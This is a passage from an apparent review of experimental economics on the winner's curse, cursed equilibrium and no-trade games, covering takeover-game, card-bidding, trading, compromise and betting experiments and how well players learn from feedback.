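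Average offers changed little over a hundred rounds. They fell slightly in the version that started at 1, but in the other two versions the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

The averages combine several kinds of player, whom Selten and colleagues sorted by the offer each student made most often. Ten of the 54 had settled on the best offer, including seven of the 15 students who said they had taken a game theory course and three of the 36 who said they had not. Eight seem to have offered as much as they could without risking more than their 20-point income. Two offered 99, the highest bid allowed. Two offered zero, although in their version they could have made a small profit without any risk. The largest group, 29 students whom Selten and colleagues call adapters, followed no rule of this kind.

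Their explanation compares an adapter to an archer who has missed a tree trunk on the left and aims further right next time. It doesn't involve beliefs about the seller. A buyer who gets the company sees that she could have paid less, so she lowers her next offer. One who doesn't get it sees that she could have profited by offering more, so she raises it. The two kinds of regret balance somewhere in the middle of the range, and nothing moves her towards the best offer. In all three versions, students who changed their offers moved in the predicted direction more often than they would have by chance.

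Selten and colleagues also used this idea to calculate the offer at which the expected regret from offering too much equals that from offering too little, counting actual losses twice because people tend to mind losses more than missed gains.

| Lowest possible value | Best offer | Fully cursed offer | Offer at which regrets balance | Adapters' average offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 37 or 38 | 48 | 44.5 |
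| 11 | 21 or 22 | 46 | 57 | 54.7 |
| 21 | 41 or 42 | 55 | 65 | 64.1 |

(Their paper lists 44.5 as the balancing offer in the first row, the same as the observed average, but their formula gives about 48.) Balancing regrets comes closer to the adapters' offers in every row than full cursedness, whose prediction is always too low, by between two and four standard errors. The comparison leaves out nearly half the students, whose offers seemed to follow some other rule, but it still shows that a person can keep offering too much for a hundred rounds while reacting sensibly to each result.

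The students also had little reason to think harder. In the version that started at 1, an offer of 44.5 lost about 5 points a round, worth around 7 pfennigs, and they received 20 points a round anyway.

### Why the results of each round teach so little

Even a buyer who tries to learn from her profits will find it hard. At any offer between 0 and 100, one purchase in three makes money, because a purchase is profitable only when the company's value to the seller is more than two-thirds of the offer. Suppose she offers 50 for ten rounds and 30 for another ten. The lower offer is better by 4 points a round on average, but profits vary so much that the difference between her two ten-round averages has a standard error of nearly 6 points. The offer of 50 will look better roughly one time in four.

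If that is the obstacle, steadier payoffs should help. In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Bereby-Meyer and Grosskopf (2002) reduced the variance of payoffs in the takeover game and found that people did better, though they still fell for the curse. In the published version (2008), they argue that the curse persists because results vary too much to be clear and people adjust to whatever happened last.

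Their working paper also has a result that neither noise nor cursedness explains. People still offered too much when they were told the expected profit from every possible offer, although someone with that information doesn't need to reason about the seller. Bereby-Meyer and Grosskopf suggest that this is partly because people enjoy gambling. But a taste for gambling would not explain why people offered too little in Holt and Sherman's lowest-value version. The two findings are compatible if a taste for gambling adds to the mistake in games where the best choice is to do nothing, which is also where boredom would matter most.

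Buyers seem to give too much weight to recent results. In *Recency, Records and Recaps*, Fudenberg and Peysakhovich studied a simple adverse-selection problem of the same type and found that learning models that heavily discount older results fit people's choices better than Bayesian Nash equilibrium or cursed equilibrium. A buyer who learns this way does not average her results over many rounds, so one lucky purchase is enough to push her offers back up.

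Fudenberg and Peysakhovich found that giving subjects a written record of past results did little to improve their offers, so poor memory was not the only problem. Information about what other choices would have earned also did little. Averages of past results helped much more, so subjects could evidently act on a good summary but did not make one for themselves. They adjusted their offers when given the averages, but nothing suggests that they understood why high offers lose money.

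Buyers may also have trouble learning if they find out what a company was worth only when they buy it. A buyer who offers 10 buys about two companies in 20 rounds, so she has very little to learn from. In Holt and Sherman's lowest-value version, a buyer who offers 81 cents never sees the companies worth more than that to their owners, and those companies are the reason to offer more.

In the original game, however, she can learn from the companies she buys. Suppose she has been offering 50. The companies she buys are worth 37.5 to her on average. If she wrongly takes this as the average value of all companies, her best offer is half of it, or about 19. Companies bought at 19 are worth about 14 to her on average, so she cuts her offer to 7, and then to less than 3. She nearly reaches the right answer without understanding why it is right. Ignacio Esponda built a theory, behavioural equilibrium,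 around buyers who learn in this way. It too fitted Fudenberg and Peysakhovich's data less well than recency did, perhaps because a buyer needs many purchases at each price before her averages are reliable.

Seeing every company's value can even hinder this process. It keeps reminding the buyer that companies are worth 75 to her on average, and after each refusal she sees a profit she missed. This may partly explain why the students in Bonn, who saw every value, learned so little.

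Direct attempts to teach the game have had mixed success. People understood it no better when experimenters asked them to compare versions with different numbers, gave them a full record of their offers and results, or replaced the computer with a human seller. But Idson, Chugh and colleagues (2004) reported in *Overcoming Focusing Failures in Competitive Environments* that they could reduce the bias by drawing on research into how people learn from comparing examples.

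### Sellers who send messages

Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2016) did find improvement in a takeover experiment with human sellers, reported in *Experience and gender effects in acquisition experiment with value messages*. In Jena, 376 students played 30 rounds, keeping the role of buyer or seller throughout and meeting a new, randomly chosen partner each round. Before each offer, the seller sent the buyer a true or false message about the company's value.

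They also varied the company's value to the seller, which in each round was a fraction q of its value to the buyer. Both players knew q, which was between 10 and 90 per cent (in the original game it is two-thirds). The company's value to the buyer ranged from 5 to 95. A seller who wants the highest price will exaggerate the company's value, however much it is worth, so a rational buyer should ignore the message. She should offer 100 × q, which is enough to buy any company, when q is below one half, and nothing when q is above one half.

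Fully cursed buyers who ignored the message would instead offer about 25 whenever q is 25 per cent or more. This is too little when q is 40 per cent and too much when it is 70, so both of the mistakes Holt and Sherman described are possible in the experiment. The buyers made both, often offering too little when q was below one half and continuing to make offers that lost money on average when q was above one half.

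Buyers' offers moved closer to the best offers over the 30 rounds, at every level of q. The share of offers at least as high as the company's value to the buyer fell from 31 per cent in the first ten rounds to 23 per cent in the last ten. A buyer could not gain if the seller accepted such an offer, and sellers almost always did. Buyers saw only their own payoffs, so they learned a company's value only if they bought it. They still made more progress than the students in Bonn, who had 100 rounds and complete information.

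It is less clear what they had learned. Sellers exaggerated about 70 per cent of the time throughout, and told the truth in only about one round in six. Buyers grew more suspicious: the share of offers that a seller would have refused if her message were true rose from half in the first ten rounds to nearly two-thirds in the last ten. But they may have learned that sellers lie without learning that acceptance is bad news. A buyer who distrusts exaggerated messages will cut her offers, and when q is high this also happens to protect her from the winner's curse.

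Di Cagno and colleagues could have separated the two lessons with a group that received no messages, but their four treatments varied only what players knew about each other's gender and field of study. Their statistical analysis suggests that buyers were reacting to what happened in earlier rounds, as adapters would. Buyers discounted the message more after a round in which the seller had exaggerated heavily, and less after a round in which they had made a good profit.

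### Taking the seller's side

Ball and colleagues gave people experience as both buyer and seller, and it did not eliminate the curse. The seller's decision is easy, because they only have to accept if the price covers what the company is worth to them. Anyone who has played the seller has turned down low offers for good companies and accepted them for bad ones, so it seems natural to expect this to teach them what an acceptance means when they are the buyer.

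One possible reason is that the seller's job is too easy for players to learn anything from it. The seller compares two numbers and never has to ask what his answer would tell the buyer. In *Endogenous role assignment and team performance*, Cooper and Sutter had buyers and sellers play the takeover game as teams. The buyer's job is harder, so a team should do better when its abler member is the buyer. When teammates could choose their roles together, the abler one tended to become the buyer, but the teams did worse overall because choosing roles disrupted learning.

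Tan (2025), in *The Winner's Curse in a Takeover Game with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, returns to the effect of role experience in a game where the buyer also knows something the seller does not. In the original game, the buyer makes her offer before seeing anything from the seller, so CSE predicts the same offer as ordinary cursed equilibrium. But when the buyer has private information too, her offer can reveal some of it, and a cursed seller will learn too little from the price.

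Tan applies CSE to this game and shows that how much information the two sides exchange, and how efficiently they trade, depend on the size of the stakes and on how unequal their information is. One of Tan's two experiments examines unequal information, and the other tests whether experience in different roles changes cursed behaviour. Only the seller's choice depends on private information in the original game, but here the buyer's offer does too, so switching roles could teach something in both directions. A former buyer who becomes a seller knows from experience that a buyer's offer depends on her information.

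## The takeover game without a human seller

If a buyer knows that a machine will sell whenever her offer covers the value and she still overpays, a false belief about how another person behaves can't be the whole cause. The students in Bonn overpaid a machine for a hundred rounds. But someone might still think of a computer as a stand-in for a person, so Gary Charness and Dan Levin removed the seller altogether in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*.

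### Bidding for cards

Their 388 participants, recruited at the University of California, Santa Barbara, saw 100 cards on a screen, one for each value from 0 to 99. The computer turned the cards face down and shuffled them. Each participant named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, she paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Otherwise she paid and received nothing. The arithmetic is the same as in the takeover game, but the instructions contain no seller or company.

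Everyone played 60 rounds, usually 30 with one set of cards and 30 with another. They saw the card's value after every round and had a full record of their results on the screen. One round in ten counted for money, at 10 cents a point.

| Values on the cards | Best bid | Fully cursed bid, treating the rule as a seller | Average bid, by group | Share of bids that were best, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
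| 0 to 99 | 0 | 37.5 | 29 to 39 | 8% to 40% |
| 20 to 119 | 40 | 62.5 | 63 and 68 | 2% and 3% |
| 0 or 99 | 0 | 0 | 36 to 60 | 30% to 59% |
| 20 or 119 | 20 | 20 | 52 and 55 | 49% and 58% |

When values ran from 0 to 99, buyers still suffered the winner's curse without a human seller. Average bids were close to what a fully cursed buyer would offer, but partly because they included many bids of zero. The other bids averaged in the 40s, more than even a fully cursed buyer would offer.

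Boredom could also keep people from bidding zero, so Charness and Levin ran the version with values from 20 to 119, where the best bid, 40, makes a small profit. More than 80 per cent of bids were too high. But the stakes were low. A bid of 40 earns about 1 point a round on average and a bid of 68 loses about 1, so the typical mistake cost 20 cents in a round that counted.

Some groups received longer instructions with more worked examples. These instructions raised the share of zero bids by 18 or 19 percentage points in the original version, but in the 20-to-119 version the average bid rose from 63 to 68. The examples may have drawn attention to zero without teaching people how to work out a bid.

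### Only two possible values

The task becomes much simpler when half the cards are worth 0 and half are worth 99. A bid between 1 and 98 buys the same cards as a bid of 0 but costs more, so the only bids worth considering are 0, which is safe, and 99, which buys every card. Someone who bids 99 loses 99 half the time and gains 49.5 half the time, an average loss of 24.75.

A fully cursed buyer correctly bids 0. She thinks a bid below 99 succeeds half the time and that whatever she buys is worth 74.25 to her on average, so she values a bid of 0 at about 37 and a bid of 99 at −24.75. A level-1 buyer who expects a coin flip to decide whether her bid succeeds also bids 0, as in the original game.

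The participants mostly avoided the senseless bids between 0 and 99, but over 40 per cent of all bids were 99 or 100. They could lose more in this simpler game than in the one with a hundred possible values. Someone who bids 68 in the hundred-value game loses about 12 points a round, half as much as someone in the simpler game who works out that only 0 and 99 make sense and then picks 99.

To test whether the high bidders liked the gamble, Charness and Levin gave 86 other people a single choice among four coin-flip lotteries with the same payoffs as bids of 0, 33, 66 and 99 (or, for some of them, the equivalent bids with cards worth 20 or 119). Eighty per cent chose the lottery that matched the best bid. Charness and Levin conclude that most high bidders did not want the gamble and had failed to see that they were taking it.

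The evidence for this is stronger with cards worth 0 or 99, where only 4 of 46 people took the lottery that matched a bid of 99. With cards worth 20 or 119, 9 of 40 people took the risky lottery, while about a third of bids in the card game were 119 or 120. With so few people, that gap could be due to chance. The lottery choosers also decided only once, so they could not get bored with the safe option.

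### What thirty rounds of feedback taught

Participants learned which bids to rule out. With cards worth 0 or 99, senseless bids fell from 17 per cent in the first ten rounds to 4 per cent in the last ten. Participants made much less progress in choosing between the two remaining bids. The share of zero bids rose only slightly, both with these cards and with values from 0 to 99, and overbidding stayed about the same when the values started at 20.

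From round to round, participants behaved like the adapters in Bonn. In the 20-to-119 version, people who had just failed to buy were more than twice as likely to raise their next bid as to lower it. People who had just bought were more likely to lower it, even if they had made a profit.

Some evidence suggests that what people learn in one version of the game transfers to another. People who had already played with two values bid zero 13 to 15 percentage points more often when they moved on to a hundred values. But zero was the best bid in both games, so they could have carried over the answer without the reasoning. Starting with cards worth 20 or 119 and then moving to values from 20 to 119 would have been a better test, because the best bid changes from 20 to 40. Charness and Levin ran those two versions only in the opposite order.

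### One uncertain firm or two certain ones

If the difficulty is not about other people, it may be about uncertainty. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, tested this with 371 online workers, who also faced a published rule instead of a seller. Half of them made an offer for one firm that was equally likely to have a low or a high value, for example 20 or 120. The other half faced two firms, one worth 20 and one worth 120, and named a single price that applied to both. As usual, a firm was worth 50 per cent more to the buyer, and she bought any firm whose value her price covered. With one firm the payoffs were doubled, so that the averages match:

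| Offer | One firm, worth 20 or 120 | Two firms, worth 20 and 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 or 0, equally likely (average 10) | 10 |
| 120 | −180 or +120, equally likely (average −30) | 10 − 100 + 60 = −30 |

With two firms, a buyer who offers 120 loses 90 on the cheap firm and gains 60 on the expensive one. She should offer 20 in both versions, unless she is very fond of risk.

In twenty rounds the values were far apart, as in this example, and the low offer was best. In five more rounds they were close together, for example 50 and 54, and the high offer was best. With one firm of uncertain value, an offer of 54 earns the buyer 42 or 54, while an offer of 50 earns 50 or nothing, so 54 is better whatever the buyer's attitude to risk. Someone who always offers the low value, or always the high one, chooses wrongly in one of the two parts. Participants received no feedback.

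Martínez-Marquina and colleagues counted people as playing optimally if they offered the low value in the last five of the twenty rounds and the high value in all five of the others. With one uncertain firm, 19.7 per cent did so, compared with 41.5 per cent with two certain firms. They call this difference the power of certainty.

A liking for risk does not explain the difference, which remained after controlling for how people chose between equivalent lotteries. It also appeared in the five rounds where risk doesn't matter, with 48 per cent choosing the best offer throughout when there was one firm and 65 per cent when there were two.

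A separate group bid for a single firm whose value they knew, and only 62.6 per cent consistently offered exactly that value. The share playing optimally was therefore about 43 percentage points lower with one uncertain firm than with one known firm. Roughly half of this drop came from having to think about two values and half from not knowing which was real. When this group went on to the two-value games, the gap between the one-firm and two-firm games reappeared, with 27.8 per cent playing optimally with one firm and 47.2 per cent with two.

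Certainty also helped more than experience did. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues reanalysed Charness and Levin's data from the game with cards worth 20 or 119. They found that the share of best bids rose from 51 per cent in the first ten rounds to 56 per cent in the next ten, then fell to 54. In their own experiment, which had twenty rounds without feedback, certainty raised the share of best bids by 10 to 12 percentage points.

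Having two firms may help because a buyer can't work out her profit from an offer of 120 without counting the loss on the less valuable one. With one uncertain firm, she can imagine that it is worth 120, work out that she would gain 60, and stop there. People's written advice to a future participant fits this explanation. About 53 per cent of those with two firms mentioned all four combinations of offer and value, compared with 27 per cent of those with one. Once Martínez-Marquina and colleagues allowed for this difference, the gap in optimal play between the two groups shrank by more than half. But people who reason well may both play better and write fuller advice, so the advice is weaker evidence than the comparison between treatments.

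Reading good advice did not eliminate the difference between the two versions either. New participants read five pieces of advice each, and in both versions nearly all of them saw at least one that covered all four combinations. With two firms, 72.5 per cent then played optimally, but with one uncertain firm only 24.4 per cent did. Each group had only about 40 people.

Shengwu Li's idea of obvious dominance offers another explanation. An option is obviously dominant if its worst result is at least as good as the best result of any alternative. The low offer is obviously dominant with two firms, where it pays 10 and the high offer loses 30. It is not obviously dominant with one uncertain firm, because it can pay nothing and the high offer can pay 120. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, since many of their participants seemed not to consider all the results.

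### Can cursedness apply to a machine?

On Eyster and Rabin's own reading of their model, a cursed buyer merely fails to think through why higher offers succeed more often, so she can make the same mistake with a deck of cards. Charness and Levin accept that their results are "arguably not inconsistent" with this. The formula also does fairly well when the cards have a hundred values, particularly in the 20-to-119 version, where it gives 62.5 and the two groups averaged 63 and 68. On this evidence, the claim that buyers hold false beliefs about people fails, but cursed equilibrium may still describe what they do.

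The two-value games are harder for a defender of cursed equilibrium to explain. The formula predicts perfect play with Charness and Levin's two-value cards and in all 25 rounds that Martínez-Marquina and colleagues ran. With values of 20 and 120, for example, a fully cursed buyer thinks that any firm she gets is worth 105 to her, so bidding 20 looks much better than bidding 120. With values of 50 and 54, she prefers to bid 54, which is also correct. Yet four people in five did not play optimally when the firm's value was uncertain.

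A defender can answer that these people made a different mistake. A bid of 99 buys every card, whether it is worth 0 or 99, so there is no link between acceptance and value for the buyer to miss. She has taken a bad gamble, perhaps because she was thinking about the gain. In the study by Martínez-Marquina and colleagues, some people focused on the large gain when giving advice about the single uncertain firm, and most of them turned down the same gamble when they saw it as a lottery.

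If many people misjudge a gamble that involves no adverse selection, the same error could cause some of the overbidding in the game with a hundred possible values. An economist who fits χ to those bids would attribute that overbidding to cursedness.

Cohen and Li accept part of the criticism. They regard cursed play as the form a broader error takes in games, and they say cursed rationalizability does not explain the errors people make in decisions with no other players. They also doubt that a simple model built from game theory could explain both kinds of error.

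Ellis and Spiegler (2026), in *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*, instead treat inference as a chain of steps along a diagram of causes. In the takeover game, the company's value and the buyer's offer together determine whether the sale goes through. A buyer who knows her offer can work forward to how likely a sale is, but to reason correctly she must also work back from a sale that has not happened yet to the company's value. Ellis and Spiegler suppose that people find it harder to reason from hypothetical events than from things they know. Their explanation applies equally whether the seller is a person, a computer or a card. They attribute the better play in the game with two certain firms to its different diagram.

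In its simplest form, Ellis and Spiegler's theory has trouble explaining why so few people made the right offer for the single uncertain firm. A buyer who draws no conclusion from a hypothetical sale makes the same calculation as a fully cursed buyer, and in the two-value game that calculation gives the right offer. The theory would need some further limit on reasoning to account for the mistakes.

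Esponda and Vespa's *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* found evidence of the same general difficulty in overbidding in auctions and in the Ellsberg paradox, in which people's bets on an urn of partly unknown contents contradict one another. The Ellsberg problem has no opponent. Both anomalies arose largely because people chose differently without prompting than they did when the experimenters directed their attention to the cases where their choice mattered.

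Wrong beliefs about people could still matter in other games. The takeover game leaves little room for them because the seller's choice is so easy to predict, which may be why buyers understood the game no better when a human replaced the computer. A bidder in an auction has to guess how rivals turn uncertain estimates into bids, and a voter has to guess how others weigh their evidence. Playing against a machine that follows a known rule removes more of the problem in those games, so if players did better against one, that would be stronger evidence that beliefs about people were part of the trouble.

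## Trades and contests that at least one side should refuse

In the takeover game every sale creates value, so some price would leave both sides better off, but many deals create no value. When two people bet, or trade a share only because each has a private opinion of what it is worth, one side's gain is the other's loss. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey, and separately Jean Tirole, proved in 1982 that rational people who start from the same beliefs never make such trades on private information alone. Each side wants the deal only when it is bad for the other, so the other side's agreement is a reason to refuse.

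Experimenters can run these games with the players moving simultaneously or in turn. A player's "yes" matters only if the other player also says yes, so a rational player considers what the other's yes would mean, whether or not she has already seen it. In the three-state trading game, cursed equilibrium and CSE also predict the same play under both timings, while SCE predicts a mistake only when the players move simultaneously.

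### Naming a price for an asset both sides value equally

In *No Trade*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2007) gave a seller an asset worth the same to him and to a buyer. Each player saw a private number, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Depending on the session, the asset was worth the average of the two numbers, the lower one or the higher one. Under one set of rules, the seller named a price and the buyer accepted or refused it. Under the other, the buyer bid without seeing the seller's price, and they traded at that price if her bid was at least as high.

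Rational players should never trade. Suppose some did trade at a price of 60. Among the players willing to trade at that price, take the seller with the highest number and the buyer with the lowest. All the sellers this buyer might trade with have numbers no higher than this seller's, so if buying is profitable for her on average, the asset must be worth more than 60 when the two meet. All the buyers this seller might trade with have numbers no lower than this buyer's, so if selling is profitable for him on average, the asset must be worth less than 60 when the two meet. The asset can't be worth both. The argument holds for any attitude to risk, because the two numbers together determine the value exactly.

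Now take a seller with the number 40 when the asset is worth the average. The asset can't be worth more than 70, so he can't lose by asking for 70 or more. A fully cursed seller asks for 60. He correctly expects three buyers in ten to accept, but he thinks the asset is worth 45 on average whether they accept or not, so he expects to make 15 on each sale. The buyers who accept have numbers above 70, so the assets he sells are worth 62.5 on average, and he loses an average of 2.5 per sale.

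The 86 participants, all Princeton students, played 20 rounds each, with a new partner and a randomly chosen role each time. After each round, they saw the other player's number and choice.

| Asset is worth | Timing | Rounds with a trade | Seller's average gain per round | Seller's average gain if every buyer had accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the numbers | In turn | 31.9% | −1.5 | +13.9 |
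| Average of the numbers | At once | 26.7% | −1.1 | +9.8 |
| Lower number | In turn | 24.2% | −1.3 | +15.1 |
| Lower number | At once | 16.7% | +1.3 | +19.4 |
| Higher number | In turn | 30.8% | −2.4 | +12.0 |
| Higher number | At once | 21.7% | −2.8 | +8.1 |

Sellers chose prices that would have earned a good profit if buyers had accepted whatever numbers they had. But buyers accepted mainly when their numbers were high, and sellers lost money in five of the six versions. About 70 per cent of prices were too low to rule out a loss.

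Carrillo and Palfrey compared behaviour in the version where players move in turn with a model in which everyone is fully cursed. For example, when the asset is worth the average of the two players' numbers, a fully cursed buyer with the number b accepts any price below 25 + b/2. The model correctly classified 80 to 88 per cent of buyers' decisions, about as well as the best curves Carrillo and Palfrey could fit to the data. It also predicted trade in 21 to 29 per cent of rounds, close to the actual 24 to 32 per cent.

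The fit for buyers is limited evidence that they were cursed. A fully cursed buyer ignores what the price reveals about the seller's number, but sellers' prices followed their numbers only loosely, so the price revealed little. A rough calculation from Carrillo and Palfrey's estimates suggests that when the asset is worth the average, a buyer with a number of 50 or more who used this information correctly would have a price limit within about ten points of the cursed buyer's. Buyers with lower numbers rarely traded. So the buyers may have been cursed, or they may have read prices sensibly and taken advantage of sellers who asked too little.

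The model did less well with sellers. It predicted that they would lose money only when the asset was worth the higher number, but sellers lost money in all three versions in which players moved in turn. It also did not explain why people traded in 11 to 15 per cent of the rounds in which the buyer's number was below the seller's, since fully cursed players never trade in those rounds. Carrillo and Palfrey left partial cursedness, random error and limited steps of reasoning for later work.

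The effect of timing is harder to explain. People traded more often when the buyer saw the price first, whatever the asset was worth. If seeing the other side's move made people more careful, they should have traded less. Carrillo and Palfrey did not solve the cursed model for the version with bids, but a buyer in that version should bid whatever she thinks the asset is worth, because she pays the seller's price. Fully cursed bids would average about 50 when the asset is worth the average of the two numbers, 33 when it is worth the lower and 67 when it is worth the higher. Actual bids averaged 42, 25 and 54. Some buyers may have bid too low because they overlooked that a higher bid could not raise the price they paid.

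The extra trades were not necessarily mistakes by the buyers, since so many sellers asked too little. Nobody played under both sets of rules, and five of the six versions had only 12 participants each.

Players showed no clear sign of learning. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, trade became less common in four versions and more common in two. Carrillo and Palfrey found no significant change in players' choices in nine of twelve statistical tests. But sellers had little to learn from, since each person was the seller in about ten rounds and sold in only two or three of them. When the asset was worth the average and players moved in turn, sellers lost an average of 4.6 per sale, with a standard deviation of 14.5.

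### Fight or settle

In *The Compromise Game* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2008), two players each learn their own strength, a number from 1 to 100, and choose to fight or retreat. If either fights, the stronger player gets 1 and the weaker gets 0. If both retreat, each gets 0.50 in some sessions and 0.39 in others. (In cash, winning paid 57 cents and losing paid 3 cents.) Countries deciding whether to go to war and the two sides in a lawsuit face a similar choice.

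A player's choice matters only if the opponent retreats, and weak players are the ones who retreat. Suppose settling pays 0.50 and everyone with a strength below 60 retreats. An opponent who retreats is then equally likely to have any strength below 60, so a player with a strength of 40 would beat him two times in three. She should fight, as should anyone with a strength above 30. If everyone works this out, only players with strengths below 30 still retreat, so anyone above 15 should fight. The cut-off keeps halving until everybody fights. Everybody also ends up fighting under other payoffs, as long as winning beats settling and settling beats losing, even if winning is only slightly better than settling and losing is disastrous.

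A fully cursed player doesn't infer that an opponent who retreats is probably weak. She expects to win with a probability equal to her strength divided by 100, so she fights when her strength is above 50 if settling pays 0.50, or above 39 if it pays 0.39. A level-1 player does the same.

Carrillo and Palfrey had 56 students each play 20 rounds moving simultaneously and 20 moving in turn, unlike in the trading experiment, where no one played both timings. In every version, players chose to fight between 50 and 70 per cent of the time, and in some sessions both players settled in nearly a quarter of the rounds. More than 97 per cent of choices fitted a rule of fighting whenever one's strength is above a personal cut-off.

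| Cut-off strength | Settling pays 0.39 | Settling pays 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Fully cursed player | 39 | 50 |
| Median player, moving at once | 37.5 | 45.5 |
| Median first mover | 42.5 | 42 |
| Median second mover | 36 | 38 |
| Best cut-off against actual opponents | 15 to 18 | 18 to 26 |

By this measure, second movers came closer to equilibrium than first movers or simultaneous movers, but the differences were small. Once Carrillo and Palfrey allowed for the strengths that players drew, the gap between first and second movers was only marginally significant. Simultaneous movers fought slightly more often overall than second movers.

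SCE predicts a much larger difference. However cursed she is, a second mover who has seen her opponent retreat should choose the best cut-off against actual first movers, which was 18 or 26. The median second mover chose 36 or 38, so she seems to have learned something from the retreat, but much less than she could have.

Carrillo and Palfrey fitted four statistical models to the choices. Three used random error, limited steps of reasoning, or both. The fourth combined random error with cursedness, and it fitted best. It used the same formula for a second mover's beliefs that Fong and colleagues later used in CSE. The estimated χ was 0.86 when players moved in turn and 0.85 when they moved simultaneously. Cursedness alone could not explain the data because it never leads to a cut-off above 39 or 50, yet many players stronger than that retreated.

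Random error also helps to explain why second movers did better than first movers, even if seeing a retreat doesn't improve anyone's reasoning. As in the sequential trading game, mistakes cost more on average once the other side has agreed, so second movers should make fewer of them.

A taste for gambling cannot explain why players fought too little. It would lead people to bet too much in a betting game, where the gamble needs both players' agreement, but here settling needs both players' agreement, so it would lead to more fighting. Concern for fairness does not explain the error well either. Partners and strengths changed every round, so always fighting gives everyone the same earnings in the long run. When settling paid 0.39, settling every time would have wasted more than 20 per cent of the money. If second movers wanted to return the favour of a retreat, they would have fought less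 than first movers, but they fought more.

Fight rates rose between the first and second half of the rounds in four of six comparisons and fell in the other two, and none came close to 100 per cent. Players saw their opponent's strength after every round. They had also all been second movers and could have drawn on what they did in that role, but this did not lead them to fight more when they moved first. In the takeover game, too, playing the other side's role did not teach people to anticipate how that side would act.

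### Noise, limited reasoning and repeated betting

*Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention?* (Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues, 2014) reviews three experiments on betting games that resemble the three-state trading game but have more states. They are by Doron Sonsino and colleagues (2002), Ylva Søvik (2009), and Brian Rogers, Thomas Palfrey and Colin Camerer (2009). In all three, players often made bets that they would have refused in equilibrium, and they learned little over many rounds.

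Søvik (2009), in *Strength of dominance and depths of reasoning*, ran two slightly different betting games that players could solve by almost the same steps. In one, each step removed a choice that was worse whatever the opponent did. In the other, some steps removed choices that were never better and sometimes worse. This difference affected how many steps of reasoning her subjects took, which is evidence against describing each person by a fixed number of steps.

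Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer built a model to measure how much of the betting came from noise and how much from limited reasoning. In the model, players differ in how accurately they respond to payoffs, and each player thinks everyone else is less accurate than she is. Their experiment also offered a gamble as the alternative to betting, so people who liked risk could take one either way. Players still bet a lot, so a liking for risk was not the main cause. When Carrillo and Palfrey fitted an early version of this model to the compromise game, it did little better than a model with noise alone and clearly worse than one with noise and cursedness.

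*On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting* (Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues, 2015), a later study from Sonsino's group, gives the strongest evidence that repetition may not be enough to teach people to refuse. People played betting games in which the two sides together lost money. The games were designed so that even a level-1 player, or someone who especially dislikes losses, would refuse to bet. People bet anyway, and in some conditions, even after 250 rounds with immediate feedback, they still bet more often than if they had decided by flipping a coin. Erev and colleagues explain this by an initial tendency to take part, followed by slow learning from a few similar past rounds. Buyers in the takeover game also gave too much weight to a few results.

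### What people looked at before betting

A person may make a bad bet because they never considered the opponent's position, or because they considered it and drew the wrong conclusion. Brocas and colleagues tried to distinguish these reasons by hiding the payoffs in boxes on a computer screen. Participants had to hold down the mouse button on a box to see the number inside, and the computer recorded which boxes each person opened.

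The state was equally likely to be A, B or C. Player 1 learned only whether it was C, and player 2 learned only whether it was A. Each player chose whether to bet, and if either refused, both got a safe amount, which was 10 in one of the games.

- If player 2 knows that the state is A, she gets 0 by betting, so she refuses.
- If player 1 knows that the state is A or B, he needs to open player 2's box for A to find out that she will refuse there. His bet then counts only in B, where it pays him less than 10, so he should refuse. This takes one step of reasoning about the opponent.
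- If player 2 knows that the state is B or C, she has to work out that player 1 will refuse when he knows "A or B". For that she must open her own box for state A, which shows a payoff she knows she cannot get. This takes two steps.

A fully cursed player and a level-1 player both compare the average of their own two possible payoffs with the safe amount, so neither needs to know the opponent's payoffs. The experiment had five sets of payoffs, and in equilibrium players should bet in some situations and refuse in others, which lets researchers distinguish an urge to bet from poor reasoning.

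In the main version, 58 students at Caltech and UCLA played 40 rounds. When they knew the state exactly, they chose correctly at least 96 per cent of the time. The table covers the harder situations in which averaging gives a different answer from equilibrium.

| | One step, Caltech | One step, UCLA | Two steps, Caltech | Two steps, UCLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the boxes they needed | 86% | 82% | 63% | 53% |
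| Made the equilibrium choice | 63% | 48% | 27% | 22% |
| Made it after opening all those boxes | 71% | 53% | 33% | 30% |
| Made it without opening them all | 15% | 27% | 15% | 13% |

In the one-step situations, players who had not opened all the necessary boxes made the equilibrium choice only 15 or 27 per cent of the time. Random choice would have produced it half the time, so these players were following a rule that led them away from equilibrium, as averaging does. But many players, including nearly half of those at UCLA, opened every box they needed and still chose wrongly.

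Not all the departures from equilibrium behind the low two-step figures were mistakes. Brocas and colleagues found that so many opponents played badly in the two-step situations that the equilibrium choice was not the most profitable one, so a player who expected this would do better to depart from it. They found that the equilibrium choice was the most profitable in the one-step situations. There, the opponent who matters knows the state and almost always chooses correctly, so a wrong choice is an error.

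Brocas and colleagues sorted participants by the boxes they opened and the choices they made. Twelve per cent usually looked at the right boxes and chose correctly. Another 67 per cent fell into two groups that often missed relevant payoffs and roughly matched level-1 and level-2 players. The other 21 per cent tended to look at what they needed but drew the wrong conclusion, as cursed or error-prone players might. But an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Attention and Strategic Behavior in Games with Private Information*, described noise and cursedness as "not well supported".

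These shares do not show how many people were cursed. A fully cursed player has no use for the opponent's payoffs, so some of the people who looked like level-1 players could have been cursed. People may also have left boxes closed because they didn't see why the payoffs inside mattered. Another 40 students played with all the payoffs visible and chose about as well as the others. Multiplying the stakes by five also made little difference.

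Participants learned the state, the opponent's choice and their own payoff after each round. They were slightly more likely to open the right boxes and choose correctly in the second 20 rounds than in the first 20.

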